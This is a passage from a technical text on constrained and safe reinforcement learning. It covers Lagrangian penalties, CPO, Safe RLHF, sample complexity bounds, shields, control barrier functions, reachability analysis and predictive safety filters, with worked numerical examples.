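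*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) applies this idea to a system that never restarts and must keep its long-run average cost within a limit. The added part of the state records how far the running total is over or under the limit. The program updates this record with simple arithmetic, so it has to learn only the original transition probabilities. The penalty for each further violation rises with the total excess, up to a maximum, instead of being large from the first violation.

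After T steps, the lost reward and the total excess cost are both of order √T, ignoring logarithms, so the average excess per step shrinks toward zero. This rate is the best possible. Earlier efficient methods under the same general conditions had bounds of order T^(2/3). The newer method must be given the margin, which is how far below the limit a sufficiently cautious policy can keep the average cost.

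The larger state space still takes a lot of computation. The excess can take about 4T^(3/2) different values, or four million for 10,000 steps, and the number of arithmetic operations grows as S²AT^(5/2). Leaving out constants, choosing 10,000 moves in a problem the size of the board game, with 32 states and four actions, takes about 40 trillion operations.

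## Training with a price on violations

A limit on expected total cost links the choices in all the states, so a program can't choose the best action in each state separately. If each unit of cost instead subtracts a fixed price from the reward, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP and the program can again work backward from the last step, though it still has to find the right price.

### Turning a limit into a price

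Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost and L for the limit. The *Lagrangian method*, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, maximizes

J(π) − λ · (C(π) − L)

The multiplier λ is the price per unit of cost and is never negative. For a fixed λ, the term λL is the same for every policy. The rest is the expected sum of r(s, a) − λ · c(s, a) over the run, so the program only has to replace each step's reward with this penalized reward. It then compares the resulting policy's cost with the limit and adjusts the price:

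λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C(π) − L))

Here η is a step size. The price λ rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy stays below it. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that the final value of λ also shows how reward trades off against cost. If it is high, the policy is giving up a lot of reward to reduce its cost.

Consider again the three offers, where one is worth 10 points at a cost of 6 and the other two are each worth 7 points at a cost of 5, with a limit of 10 on the *average* total cost. An offer is worth taking if its reward exceeds its cost times the price λ, so the 10-point offer is worth taking when λ is below about 1.67, and the 7-point offers when λ is below 1.4.

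At λ = 1.4, the 10-point offer has a penalized reward of 10 − 8.4 = 1.6, and the others have none. Adding back the penalty for using the whole allowance, 1.4 × 10 = 14, gives 15.6. No policy within the limit can earn more than this, because its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. The linear program's policy also earned 15.6, so the ceiling is exact. According to Ding and colleagues, the lowest ceiling is always exact for a limit on expected cost if some policy stays strictly below the limit.

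They also show that the right price is at most the reward lost by switching from the best policy to such a cautious one, divided by the margin. Refusing every offer loses 15.6 points and leaves a margin of 10, so the price is at most 1.56.

Training with a price on violations can't solve the version in which every run must stay within 10. The best policy within that limit takes the two 7-point offers for 14 points, but no value of λ gives that policy the highest score after the price is subtracted.

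### Eleven updates by hand

Start with λ = 0 and η = 0.04, and suppose that the program finds the best policy for each price immediately.

| Round | λ | Offers taken | Reward | Cost | Excess | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | All three | 24 | 16 | +6 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.24 | All three | 24 | 16 | +6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.48 | All three | 24 | 16 | +6 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.72 | All three | 24 | 16 | +6 | 0.96 |
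| 5 | 0.96 | All three | 24 | 16 | +6 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 1.20 | All three | 24 | 16 | +6 | 1.44 |
| 7 | 1.44 | 10-point offer only | 10 | 6 | −4 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 1.28 | All three | 24 | 16 | +6 | 1.52 |
| 9 | 1.52 | 10-point offer only | 10 | 6 | −4 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 1.36 | All three | 24 | 16 | +6 | 1.60 |
| 11 | 1.60 | 10-point offer only | 10 | 6 | −4 | 1.44 |

After round 11 the price is back at 1.44, and rounds 7 to 11 repeat forever. Over those five rounds the average cost is exactly 10 and the average reward is 15.6. A player who picks one of the five policies at random before each run therefore plays optimally. But if training stops after round 10 and the player keeps only the latest policy, that policy's cost is 60 percent over the limit.

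The average approaches the limit because λ accumulates the excesses. As long as λ never falls to zero, the total excess so far equals λ/η, which is 1.44/0.04 = 36 after round 11. All of it comes from the first six rounds, when λ was still too low. Since λ stays bounded, the average excess per round shrinks toward zero, from 3.3 after 11 rounds to 0.36 after 101.

Fixing λ at 1.4 doesn't help either. At that value, taking none, one or both of the 7-point offers gives the same penalized reward, so the program may choose a policy with a cost of 6, 11 or 16. Ding and colleagues warn that even with the optimal multiplier, treating the constrained problem as an ordinary MDP is a mistake, which researchers call the *scalarization fallacy*.

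### Why the cost and the price oscillate

In practice, training changes the policy a little at a time, just as it changes λ. Suppose the policy already takes the 10-point offer, and let x be the average number of 7-point offers that it takes. Each of them adds 7 − 5λ to the penalized reward, and the excess cost is 6 + 5x − 10 = 5x − 4. If both quantities follow their gradients, then

dx/dt = 7 − 5λ

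dλ/dt = α · (5x − 4)

Here t is training time and α is the speed at which the price adjusts. The solution is x = 0.8 and λ = 1.4. Now suppose that the price is right but x is too high. The cost exceeds the limit, so λ rises and x starts to fall. By the time x has fallen to 0.8, λ is well above 1.4, so x goes on falling. The price then comes down, but x can't recover until λ is below 1.4 again, and by then the policy is taking too few offers. Combining the two equations gives

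d²x/dt² = −25α · (x − 0.8)

which is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The price and the policy circle the solution and never settle.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed this pattern when training a simulated robot, with the price a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. An engineer would call the usual update of λ *integral control*, because the correction depends on the sum of past errors. Stooke and colleagues replaced it with PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, a standard technique for regulating machines:

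λ = K_I · (sum of past excesses) + K_P · (present excess) + K_D · (recent rise in cost)

with a floor at zero. The constants K set the strength of each term. In the example, a proportional term of strength β adds −25β · dx/dt to the equation for x. This acts as friction, so the oscillation dies out. The derivative term raises the price while the cost is still climbing, possibly before it reaches the limit, although Stooke and colleagues caution that this term can make training unstable.

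Earlier proofs that the Lagrangian method converges assumed that λ changes much more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues object that if λ changes slowly, training may produce many policies that break the limit before λ takes full effect.

### Making the last policy meet the limit

Ding and colleagues consider guarantees about averages unsuitable for safety-critical systems, because individual policies can exceed the limit even when the average does not. They developed two methods whose *last* policy approaches the optimum.

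One method adds a bonus for randomness, called *entropy*, to the policy's objective, and a term that discourages large values of λ. The policy then changes gradually with the price, whereas in the table it jumped from taking one offer to taking all three. With an entropy bonus of weight 1 and a price of 1.4, the best policy takes the 10-point offer with probability 0.83 and each 7-point offer with probability 0.5. This single policy meets the limit with an average cost of 9.99, and its average reward is 15.3, a loss of 0.3 points. The λ term lowers the price slightly, which allows a small excess over the limit, but Ding and colleagues show that tightening the limit a little can remove any violation from the last policy.

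The other method keeps the original objective and uses *optimistic* updates, which use recent gradients to predict the next one. Its error shrinks with each update by a constant factor that depends on the problem. Ding and colleagues extend the entropy method to problems with too many states to tabulate, where its accuracy depends on how well the program can approximate the values.

### Constrained policy optimization

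A price reacts only after a policy has exceeded the limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proposed predicting the cost of each update before making it. Their method, CPO, looks for a policy close to the current one that has the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. The predicted cost of a new policy π′ is

C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

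The *cost advantage* A_C(s, a) is the current policy's advantage, calculated from costs instead of rewards. The average uses the new policy's actions but the current policy's states, because the program has data only for those states. The prediction therefore leaves out the distribution shift that the update causes.

To limit the resulting error, CPO keeps the new policy inside a *trust region*. The average KL divergence between the two policies, a measure of how differently they choose actions, may not exceed a small number δ. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is then at most

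L + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. In a one-step problem, γ is 0 and the second term disappears. The new policy faces the same mix of contexts as the old one, so the prediction is exact apart from sampling error.

With a long horizon, the second term can be very large. If γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 140, even though the discounted total can't be more than 100 when each step adds at most 1. The trust region would have to be about 20,000 times smaller to guarantee an excess of at most 1.

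Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that would keep every policy within the limit by penalizing any departure from the current policy. When γ is close to 1, this penalty is so large that the policy might hardly change. CPO instead uses a fixed trust region, which allows larger steps but provides only the weaker bound. They report that CPO raised the rewards of simulated walking robots while enforcing the limits, so typical updates do much better than the worst case.

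In practice, the program departs further from the theory. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which describes a newer method based on CPO, notes that the predictions are only first-order approximations. They match the true reward and cost in value and slope at the current policy, but can diverge from them as the policy changes. The program must also estimate reward and cost from a limited number of runs. The stronger guarantee requires a starting policy that already meets the limit, which a randomly initialized network may not do.

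### Safety Gym and a later comparison

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that record reward and cost separately. Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected more training to move from simulation to the real world, partly because it is hard to simulate how people and AI systems interact. Mistakes made while exploring would then do real harm.

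Stooke and colleagues, including Achiam, who had helped develop CPO, report that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in the Safety Gym comparison. CPO also needs a time-consuming search at each update to find an acceptable step. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues claimed the best results on Safety Gym for their own PID method.

In 2022, Sootla and colleagues tested PID control against their own method, which adds the remaining budget to the state. Even after considerable tuning, they found no significant difference between PID control and the plain Lagrangian method. The table gives their results for a simulated car that had to reach a goal. The last two columns give the costs that 90 and 99 percent of runs did not exceed.

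| Method | Average reward | Average cost | 90% of runs | 99% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Plain Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian with a limit on the worst runs | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Remaining budget in the state | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

CPO and the plain Lagrangian method reduced the average cost by only about 16 percent compared with training without a limit, and PID control reduced it by 31 percent. PID control also had the most expensive bad runs. The two methods at the bottom of the table, which look beyond the average cost, did far better and lost little reward. (Rewards varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the differences in average reward are small.)

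These figures come from runs during training, so they don't show how the finished policies would compare. They also cover one task, and the developers of the most successful method ran the test.

### Safe RLHF as a one-step case

Developers also penalize violations when training language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to score answers by predicting those preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly. In Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University introduced in 2023, people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. One learned model scores helpfulness as a reward, and another scores harm as a cost. The language model trains on the reward minus λ times the cost, and λ rises when the average cost is over the limit.

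This is a contextual bandit if one treats the prompt as the context and the whole answer as a single action. The language model writes one token at a time, but both scores apply to the finished answer, which does not affect the next prompt.

Training can oscillate even in a one-step problem, because the equations for x and λ, which describe how the price and the policy change during training, don't involve the number of steps in a run. A limit on the average also has the same weakness in one-step problems. In Safe RLHF, a clearly harmless answer has a negative cost, so it can offset a harmful one. If 99 answers each have a cost of −0.1 and one has a cost of 9, the average is slightly below zero, which satisfies a limit of zero.

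### How much data a limit requires

Learning under a limit need not take more data than learning without one, if the final policy may exceed the limit slightly. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove this for problems with S states, A actions and H steps, where each step has a reward and a cost of at most 1. They want a final policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes that is enough is

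- SAH³/ε² if the expected cost may exceed the limit by up to ε
- SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it may not exceed the limit at all

Here ζ is the margin that the most cautious policy leaves below the limit. The figure SAH³/ε² is also the minimum for a problem with no limit.

The H³ factor makes this requirement grow much faster with H than the nearly horizon-free bounds described earlier, largely because total rewards here can be as large as H. When the error is measured as a share of the maximum reward, ε/H, the requirement is SAH divided by the square of that share. One factor of H remains because the transition probabilities may differ from step to step.

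Ruling out any violation multiplies the requirement by (H/ζ)², where ζ is the margin. H is also the highest possible total cost, so H/ζ depends only on what share of that maximum the margin is.

| Steps (H) | Margin (ζ) | Margin as a share of the maximum cost | Extra factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |

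A longer horizon therefore doesn't increase the extra factor if the margin grows in proportion to the horizon. But many safety limits don't grow with the horizon, and the margin can't be larger than the limit because a run can't have fewer than zero violations. If a designer allows an average of one violation per run, however long the run is, the extra factor is at least H², which is a million at 1,000 steps.

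The factor comes from the margin Δ that the learner leaves below the limit L so that estimation errors don't push the final policy over it. Aiming for L − Δ reduces the reward somewhat. A policy can meet this lower limit by following the most cautious policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of runs and the best policy in the rest. It loses at most H points in each cautious run, or at most H · Δ/ζ on average. To keep this loss within ε/2, the learner must choose Δ no larger than ζε/(2H).

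Over K episodes, errors in the learner's estimates can add a total excess of order √(SAH³K), while aiming for a target Δ below the limit reduces the total by KΔ. The reduction offsets the excess once K reaches about SAH³/Δ², which is 4SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes when Δ = ζε/(2H). If a small excess is acceptable, the learner needs only enough episodes for the average excess, √(SAH³/K), to fall to about ε.

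No method can avoid the extra factor in general. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proves this for discounted problems in which the learner can query a simulator about any state and action. Its lower bound for a policy with no excess is SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²). Liu and colleagues translate this bound by replacing the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) with H. The bound also applies to a learner without a simulator, because a learner with one can use it to play ordinary episodes.

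The method of Vaswani and colleagues takes the margin as an input, but a designer may not know the margin. They show that the learner can estimate it to within a factor of two with about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) additional queries, so a smaller margin also takes more data to estimate.

With several limits, each can have its own multiplier. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) proves how much data is sufficient. The amount grows in proportion to the number of limits if small excesses are acceptable, and with the cube of that number if they are not. For three limits, those factors are 3 and 27. Better methods might need less data.

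### Violations while the program is learning

The figure SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) applies to the final policy, and the learner may exceed the limit many times before reaching that policy. Liu and colleagues' method even encourages this. It estimates the transition probabilities from past episodes, then adds an exploration bonus to rewards and subtracts another from costs, so unfamiliar actions appear to have higher rewards and lower costs. For each episode, it updates λ many times on the estimated model and follows a mixture of the resulting policies.

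The final policy is a mixture that runs one policy chosen at random from all the episodes each time it is used. Its expected cost is within the limit because later policies, which stay slightly below the limit, offset earlier ones that exceeded it. This is good enough if the early episodes take place in a simulator, but not if they involve patients, because later caution doesn't undo the harm. Some researchers therefore use a stricter measure that adds up only the excesses, so an episode below the limit can't cancel one above it.

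### Staying within the limit from the first round

Pacchiano and colleagues require the expected cost to stay within the limit τ in every round of a contextual bandit, including the first. A learner with no information about the actions can't meet this requirement, since any action might exceed the limit. They therefore assume that the learner is given one *safe action*, with an expected reward r₀ and an expected cost c₀ below τ. For a company, this could be its current way of sending notifications.

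The learner can begin by mixing the safe action with unfamiliar ones. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.2, the safe action has a cost of 0.1, and no action has a cost above 1. The learner can then choose an unfamiliar action with probability 1/9 and stay within the limit even if that action has a cost of 1. As it collects data, it can rule out such high costs for some actions and choose them more often. It uses optimistic estimates of rewards, as in ordinary exploration, but pessimistic estimates of costs.

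When rewards and costs are linear functions of d features, the regret over T rounds is, ignoring logarithms, of order

(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) · d√T

If the safe action's reward is 0.5, the factor in front of d√T is 6 in this example. If the safe action's cost were 0.19 instead, the learner would have much less room to explore, and the factor would be 51. Pacchiano and colleagues show that the learner does not need to be given r₀ and c₀ in advance, but it must be given the safe action.

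For a small margin τ − c₀, reducing the average regret to ε takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/(ε²(τ − c₀)²). The margin is squared here, as it is in the requirement for a sequential problem with no excess. A strict limit with little room below it therefore requires many rounds even for one-step decisions.

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) uses a similar method of exploration but requires a minimum expected reward instead of a maximum cost. Its example is a search for the best combination of treatments, starting from the best one known. The learner may accept a slightly worse expected result than that baseline, and the size of the permitted drop determines how far it can explore. With high probability, the learner meets the requirement at every stage, and its regret is of order √T · log T. But the requirement covers only the expected response, so an individual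 patient could still do badly.

In a sequential problem, the learner needs a safe policy for the whole run. It can toss a weighted coin before each run to decide whether to follow this policy or explore. If the safe policy's cost is ζ below the limit L, and an exploratory run could cost as much as H, the chance of exploring can be at most

ζ / (H − L + ζ)

If each run has 100 steps, the cost limit is 1 and the safe policy has zero cost, the learner can explore in one run out of 100. This is very slow, but the learner can explore more often as it finds better upper bounds on the cost of exploring.

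Exploring for only part of a run seems less wasteful, but it is harder to do safely. On the news page, trying an unfamiliar article doesn't make a safe one any less safe. In a sequential problem, however, a safe policy's known cost applies only to runs that follow it from the start. One exploratory action may lead to a state that the policy would never reach, and returning to the policy from there could break the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues note that researchers who limit the expected cost at every visited state have had to assume a known safe action in each of those states, and that later work has allowed for some state and action combinations being unsafe.

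## Blocking actions that lead to unavoidable violations

A car is traveling at 20 m/s toward a stopped truck 35 meters ahead, with no room to steer around it. The brakes can slow the car by 5 m/s every second, so it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop. A check on its present state finds no violation, because it hasn't hit anything yet. But even under full braking, it will hit the truck in about 2.6 seconds, at 7 m/s.

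The car is in an *unrecoverable state*, meaning it hasn't broken a limit yet, but no later action is guaranteed to keep it from breaking one. The driver's last chance to prevent the crash came a quarter of a second earlier, when the truck was 40 meters away. Training with a penalty for violations can make such crashes rarer, but it can't rule them out. When every step must be guaranteed to stay within a limit, designers often add a *safety filter*, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to an unrecoverable state.

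A filter on the news page would only have to check the article itself, because showing it can't leave the next visitor in an unrecoverable state.

### The largest safe set

A set of states is *safe* if no state in it breaks the limit and every state in it has at least one action that keeps all possible next states in the set. A decision-maker who starts in the set and picks those actions stays in it forever. The largest safe set contains every state from which a decision-maker can guarantee avoiding violations.

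This definition is circular, because whether a state belongs to the set depends on whether its successors do. We can still compute the set by starting with every state that breaks no limit and removing those where every action could lead outside the remaining set. Each removal may leave other states without a safe action, so we repeat this until there are no more states to remove.

Suppose a car moves along a row of squares at a speed between 0 and 4 squares per step. At each step, the driver changes the speed by at most one, and the car then moves forward at the new speed. The state consists of the car's speed and the number of free squares ahead. The table shows the round in which elimination removes each state, with a dash for states that remain.

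| Speed | 0 free | 1 free | 2 free | 3 free | 4 free | 5 free | 6 free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | – |

At speed 4 with two free squares, the car can brake only to speed 3, which takes it one square too far, so round 1 removes this state. With five free squares, braking from speed 4 leaves the car at speed 3 with two free squares. That state remains after round 1, but round 2 removes it, so round 3 removes the state at speed 4 with five free squares. A fourth round removes nothing, and 25 of the 35 states remain.

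Once the table exists, the filter only has to check each action by looking up the state it leads to. Suppose the car is at speed 3 with six free squares. Accelerating would take it to speed 4 with two free squares, which the table rules out, while holding speed and braking both lead to states the table allows. From any state in the safe set, at least one action passes the check.

The elimination works backward like the Bellman equation, except that a state's value is only "safe" or "not safe". A planner can treat states separately here because the limit applies to every run. The hard part is the number of states, which multiplies with every variable added to the description. Four common techniques deal with this in different ways:

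| Technique | What it must know | What it guarantees | How computation grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | A finite model that includes everything the environment might do | No violation while the environment stays within the model | With the size of the rule times the size of the model |
| Barrier function | The equations of motion and a formula for a safe set | The system stays in that set | Little work per step, but finding the formula can be hard |
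| Reachability analysis | The equations of motion and bounds on disturbances | The largest safe set, up to grid error | Exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Predictive filter | The equations of motion and a small safe set to end in | A valid backup plan at every step | With the length of the plan, again at every step |

### Shields built from a formal model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses elimination to build filters called *shields*. One example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 liters. A program learns when to open the inlet valve so that heating uses little energy. Each second, 0 to 1 liter flows out, and 1 to 2 liters flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch.

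They build and use the shield in five steps:

1. An engineer writes the rule in *temporal logic*, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "at the next step". Software turns it into an automaton, which here keeps track of how long ago the valve switched.
2. The engineer writes an *abstraction*, a coarse model of everything the environment might do. For the tank, this covers the water level and the possible flows.
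3. Software combines the two into a game in which the environment makes any move that the abstraction allows and the program sets the valve. The tank game has 602 states.
4. Elimination finds the states from which the program can always obey the rule.
5. While the program runs, the shield permits an action only if it leads to one of those states whatever the environment does.

The resulting shield stops the program from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow could add 6. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3. An alarm triggered only when the tank was nearly full would go off too late.

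The abstraction can leave out anything that doesn't affect the rule, such as how much energy the heater uses, so shields can be quick to compute even when the learning problem is complicated. Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields in two seconds or less for the tank, two grid worlds and a simulated car. But adding a second tank fed by the same pipe could raise the number of game states from 602 to about 360,000.

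A shield can give the program a list of permitted actions, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. With replacement, the program may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. In the car simulation, the unshielded program was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that a shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, a violation would be possible after that action whatever the program did next. But the abstraction has to be right, because if the environment does something the abstraction excludes, this counts as a win for the program in the game, and the shield permits every action from then on.

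### Shields that allow some risk

Elimination considers every possible outcome, however unlikely. If the brakes of the car on the row of squares can fail at any step, they can fail at every step, so elimination removes every state in which the car is moving. A *probabilistic shield* instead calculates how likely a violation is after each action, assuming the agent then acts as safely as possible, and blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold.

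Suppose the brakes fail one time in five, and a failure leaves the speed unchanged. At speed 1 with two free squares, the car crashes only if the brakes fail three times in a row, a probability of 0.8 percent. With four free squares, they must fail five times in a row, a probability of about 0.03 percent. Keeping the crash probability below 1 percent therefore requires at least two free squares, and keeping it below 0.1 percent requires at least four.

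*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested these two thresholds on a grid where an agent could slip into lava. With a shield at either threshold, the agent committed few violations and earned a high reward early in training. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept violating the rule throughout training.

Small risks add up over a run, so the same limit on the risk of each action allows more total risk in a longer run. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives an example where a safe policy and an unsafe one both use the same action in the same state, because safety depends on how often the agent uses it. No fixed list of permitted actions can separate the two policies. A filter that has to limit the risk of a whole run therefore needs to record how much risk the agent has already taken.

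### Control barrier functions

A real car's speed and position vary continuously, so we can't list its states in a table. A *control barrier function* replaces the table with a formula B that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For the car approaching the truck, a suitable formula is

B = d − v² / 10

where d is the distance to the truck and v the speed. This is the distance that would remain after full braking. At 20 m/s and 35 meters, B is −5.

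The filter permits an action only if B doesn't fall too fast. In the form that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, present, the condition is

dB/dt ≥ −α(B)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, B may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge not at all. An older condition required that B never fall, which would have made drivers brake fully for a truck a kilometer away.

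If a is the car's acceleration, then dB/dt = −v(1 + a/5). With α(B) = B, the condition becomes a ≤ 5(B/v − 1). At 20 m/s this gives:

| Distance to the truck | B | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 | 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

If a driver tries to hold a steady speed at 50 meters, the filter brakes gently, because it picks the permitted action closest to the one proposed. For a large class of machines, the condition is linear in the action, so a computer can find the closest permitted action many times a second by solving a small optimization problem.

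Ames and colleagues state the theorem that any sufficiently smooth controller satisfying the condition keeps the system in the safe set. Conversely, if some controller can keep a system inside a closed and bounded set, then a formula describing that set satisfies such a condition for some α, provided the formula's slope at the edge meets a technical requirement. So requiring the condition loses no generality, but someone still has to find a set in which the system can stay.

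For the car, the formula comes from school physics. The distance d alone would not work, because it falls at a rate of v no matter how hard the driver is braking at that instant. For more complicated machines, *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) describes deriving barrier functions from expert knowledge or from numerical methods that scale better than a full reachability calculation. Either may produce a set smaller than the largest safe one, in which case the filter also blocks some harmless actions.

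### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes the largest safe set without starting from a formula. It does this by finding the unsafe states outside that set, called the *backward reachable tube*. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, define the tube as the states from which the worst possible disturbance can force the system into failure within a given time, whatever the controller does. For an aircraft, the disturbance might be wind or a pursuing aircraft.

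The calculation works like elimination, but with distances instead of yes-or-no answers. It lays a grid over the state variables and gives each grid point a number, initially its distance from failure. It then steps backward in time. At each step, it computes a new number for each point based on where the best control and the worst disturbance would take the system, and keeps the smaller of the old and new numbers. Points that end at zero or below are in the tube.

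A grid with 31 points per variable needs 923,521 points for four variables and about 850 billion for eight. Engineers have therefore usually computed the tube once in advance, which could take hours, and looked up the result during operation. If the wind changes or a new obstacle appears, the stored result no longer applies.

Weekly and Bayen wrote a faster solver for graphics processors. It solved a standard pursuit problem with three variables in 9 milliseconds and one with four variables in 16 milliseconds, fast enough for a robot to recompute the tube each time it chooses an action. But computing time and memory still grow exponentially with the number of variables. If computing time rose only in proportion to the number of grid points, a problem with eight variables would take more than four hours, and one copy of its grid would take up 3.4 terabytes.

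### Keeping a backup plan

A system doesn't need to know every safe state if it can check that it has a way out of the one it is about to enter. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) introduced *predictive safety filters*, which do this by planning a limited number of steps ahead. Before allowing an action, the filter looks for a plan that starts with that action, breaks no limit and ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe. For the car, these could be the states in which it is stopped.

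Suppose the car is 52 meters from the truck and moving at 20 m/s, the filter acts every half second, and the driver wants to hold the car's speed. After half a second, the car would be 42 meters away and could still stop with 2 meters to spare, so the filter allows the action and stores the braking plan. Half a second later, the driver again wants to hold speed, which would leave only 32 meters. No plan could prevent a collision from there, so the filter carries out the stored braking plan and the car stops 2 meters short of the truck.

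The filter always has a valid plan to fall back on, because the unused part of a valid plan is also valid, and after the plan ends the system can stay in the known safe set. This assumes the model predicts the motion correctly.

A predictive filter doesn't need to compute over a grid of all states, but it has to solve a planning problem at every step. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that filters based on reachability or barrier functions take little computation to run once someone has computed the certificate, while a predictive filter avoids constructing a large safe set beforehand. Shorter plans take less computation but are more restrictive. From 20 m/s the car takes four seconds to stop, so a filter that plans only three seconds ahead could never let it go faster than 15 m/s.

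### A test on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, combined barrier functions with a backup plan and tested the result on a modified F-16. Their aircraft model has eight state variables, too many for the usual grid. Instead, the filter repeatedly simulates one backup maneuver, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, and finds the smallest margin to any limit along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command. The pilot has almost full control when the margin is large, and the backup maneuver takes over smoothly as the margin shrinks to zero.

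In one test, the filter had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through the ceiling and then the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits. In another, the pilot pulled back hard on the stick to exceed a limit of 4 g. The filter's commands never exceeded the limit, but the measured load did, by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to the delay between a command and the aircraft's response. The delay in their simplified model was of a kind that can't produce an overshoot.

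They report success on all 14 test points, over five flights in September 2024. That is impressive for a full-size aircraft with a pilot trying to break the limits, although the count treats small overshoots as successes. Fourteen successes are too few to show a low failure rate. Even if the tests had been independent samples of normal use, the result would have been compatible with a true failure rate of up to 19 percent.

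### Exploring when the model is unknown

All four techniques need a model, but a program that is still exploring may not have one. Most exploration methods assume that the program can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that this is rarely true of physical systems, such as a helicopter, which can't fly home after a crash.

One approach requires *returnability*, meaning that the agent could probably get back to its starting point if someone recalled it at a random moment. Exploration is safe at level 0.98 if the probability of getting back is at least 0.98, given the agent's beliefs about the environment.

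The agent must also know how to get back. In one example, two maps are equally likely. Both have a route home from a certain state, but the route goes up on one map and left on the other, and the wrong choice is fatal. Going to that state is unsafe even though a way home certainly exists, because the agent doesn't know which route is right. The definition of safety therefore requires a single return policy that works often enough across all the maps the agent considers possible.

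Deciding whether any policy meets this requirement is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It replaces the many possible maps with their average and subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action will do. They tested this condition on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometers of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could descend steep slopes but couldn't climb back up. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

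| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Rovers learned much less under stricter requirements than under looser ones, but even the strictest one tested was better than none. Applying the 0.98 requirement to the average map without the penalty did as badly as having no requirement.

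### Expanding a known safe set

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, describe an agent that starts from a few states known to be safe and explores outward. They assume that the agent knows where its actions lead but not which other states are safe, and that safety changes gradually from one state to the next. If a measurement is 0.6 above the required value, and the value can change by at most 0.2 per meter, the agent can classify every state within 3 meters as safe without visiting it.

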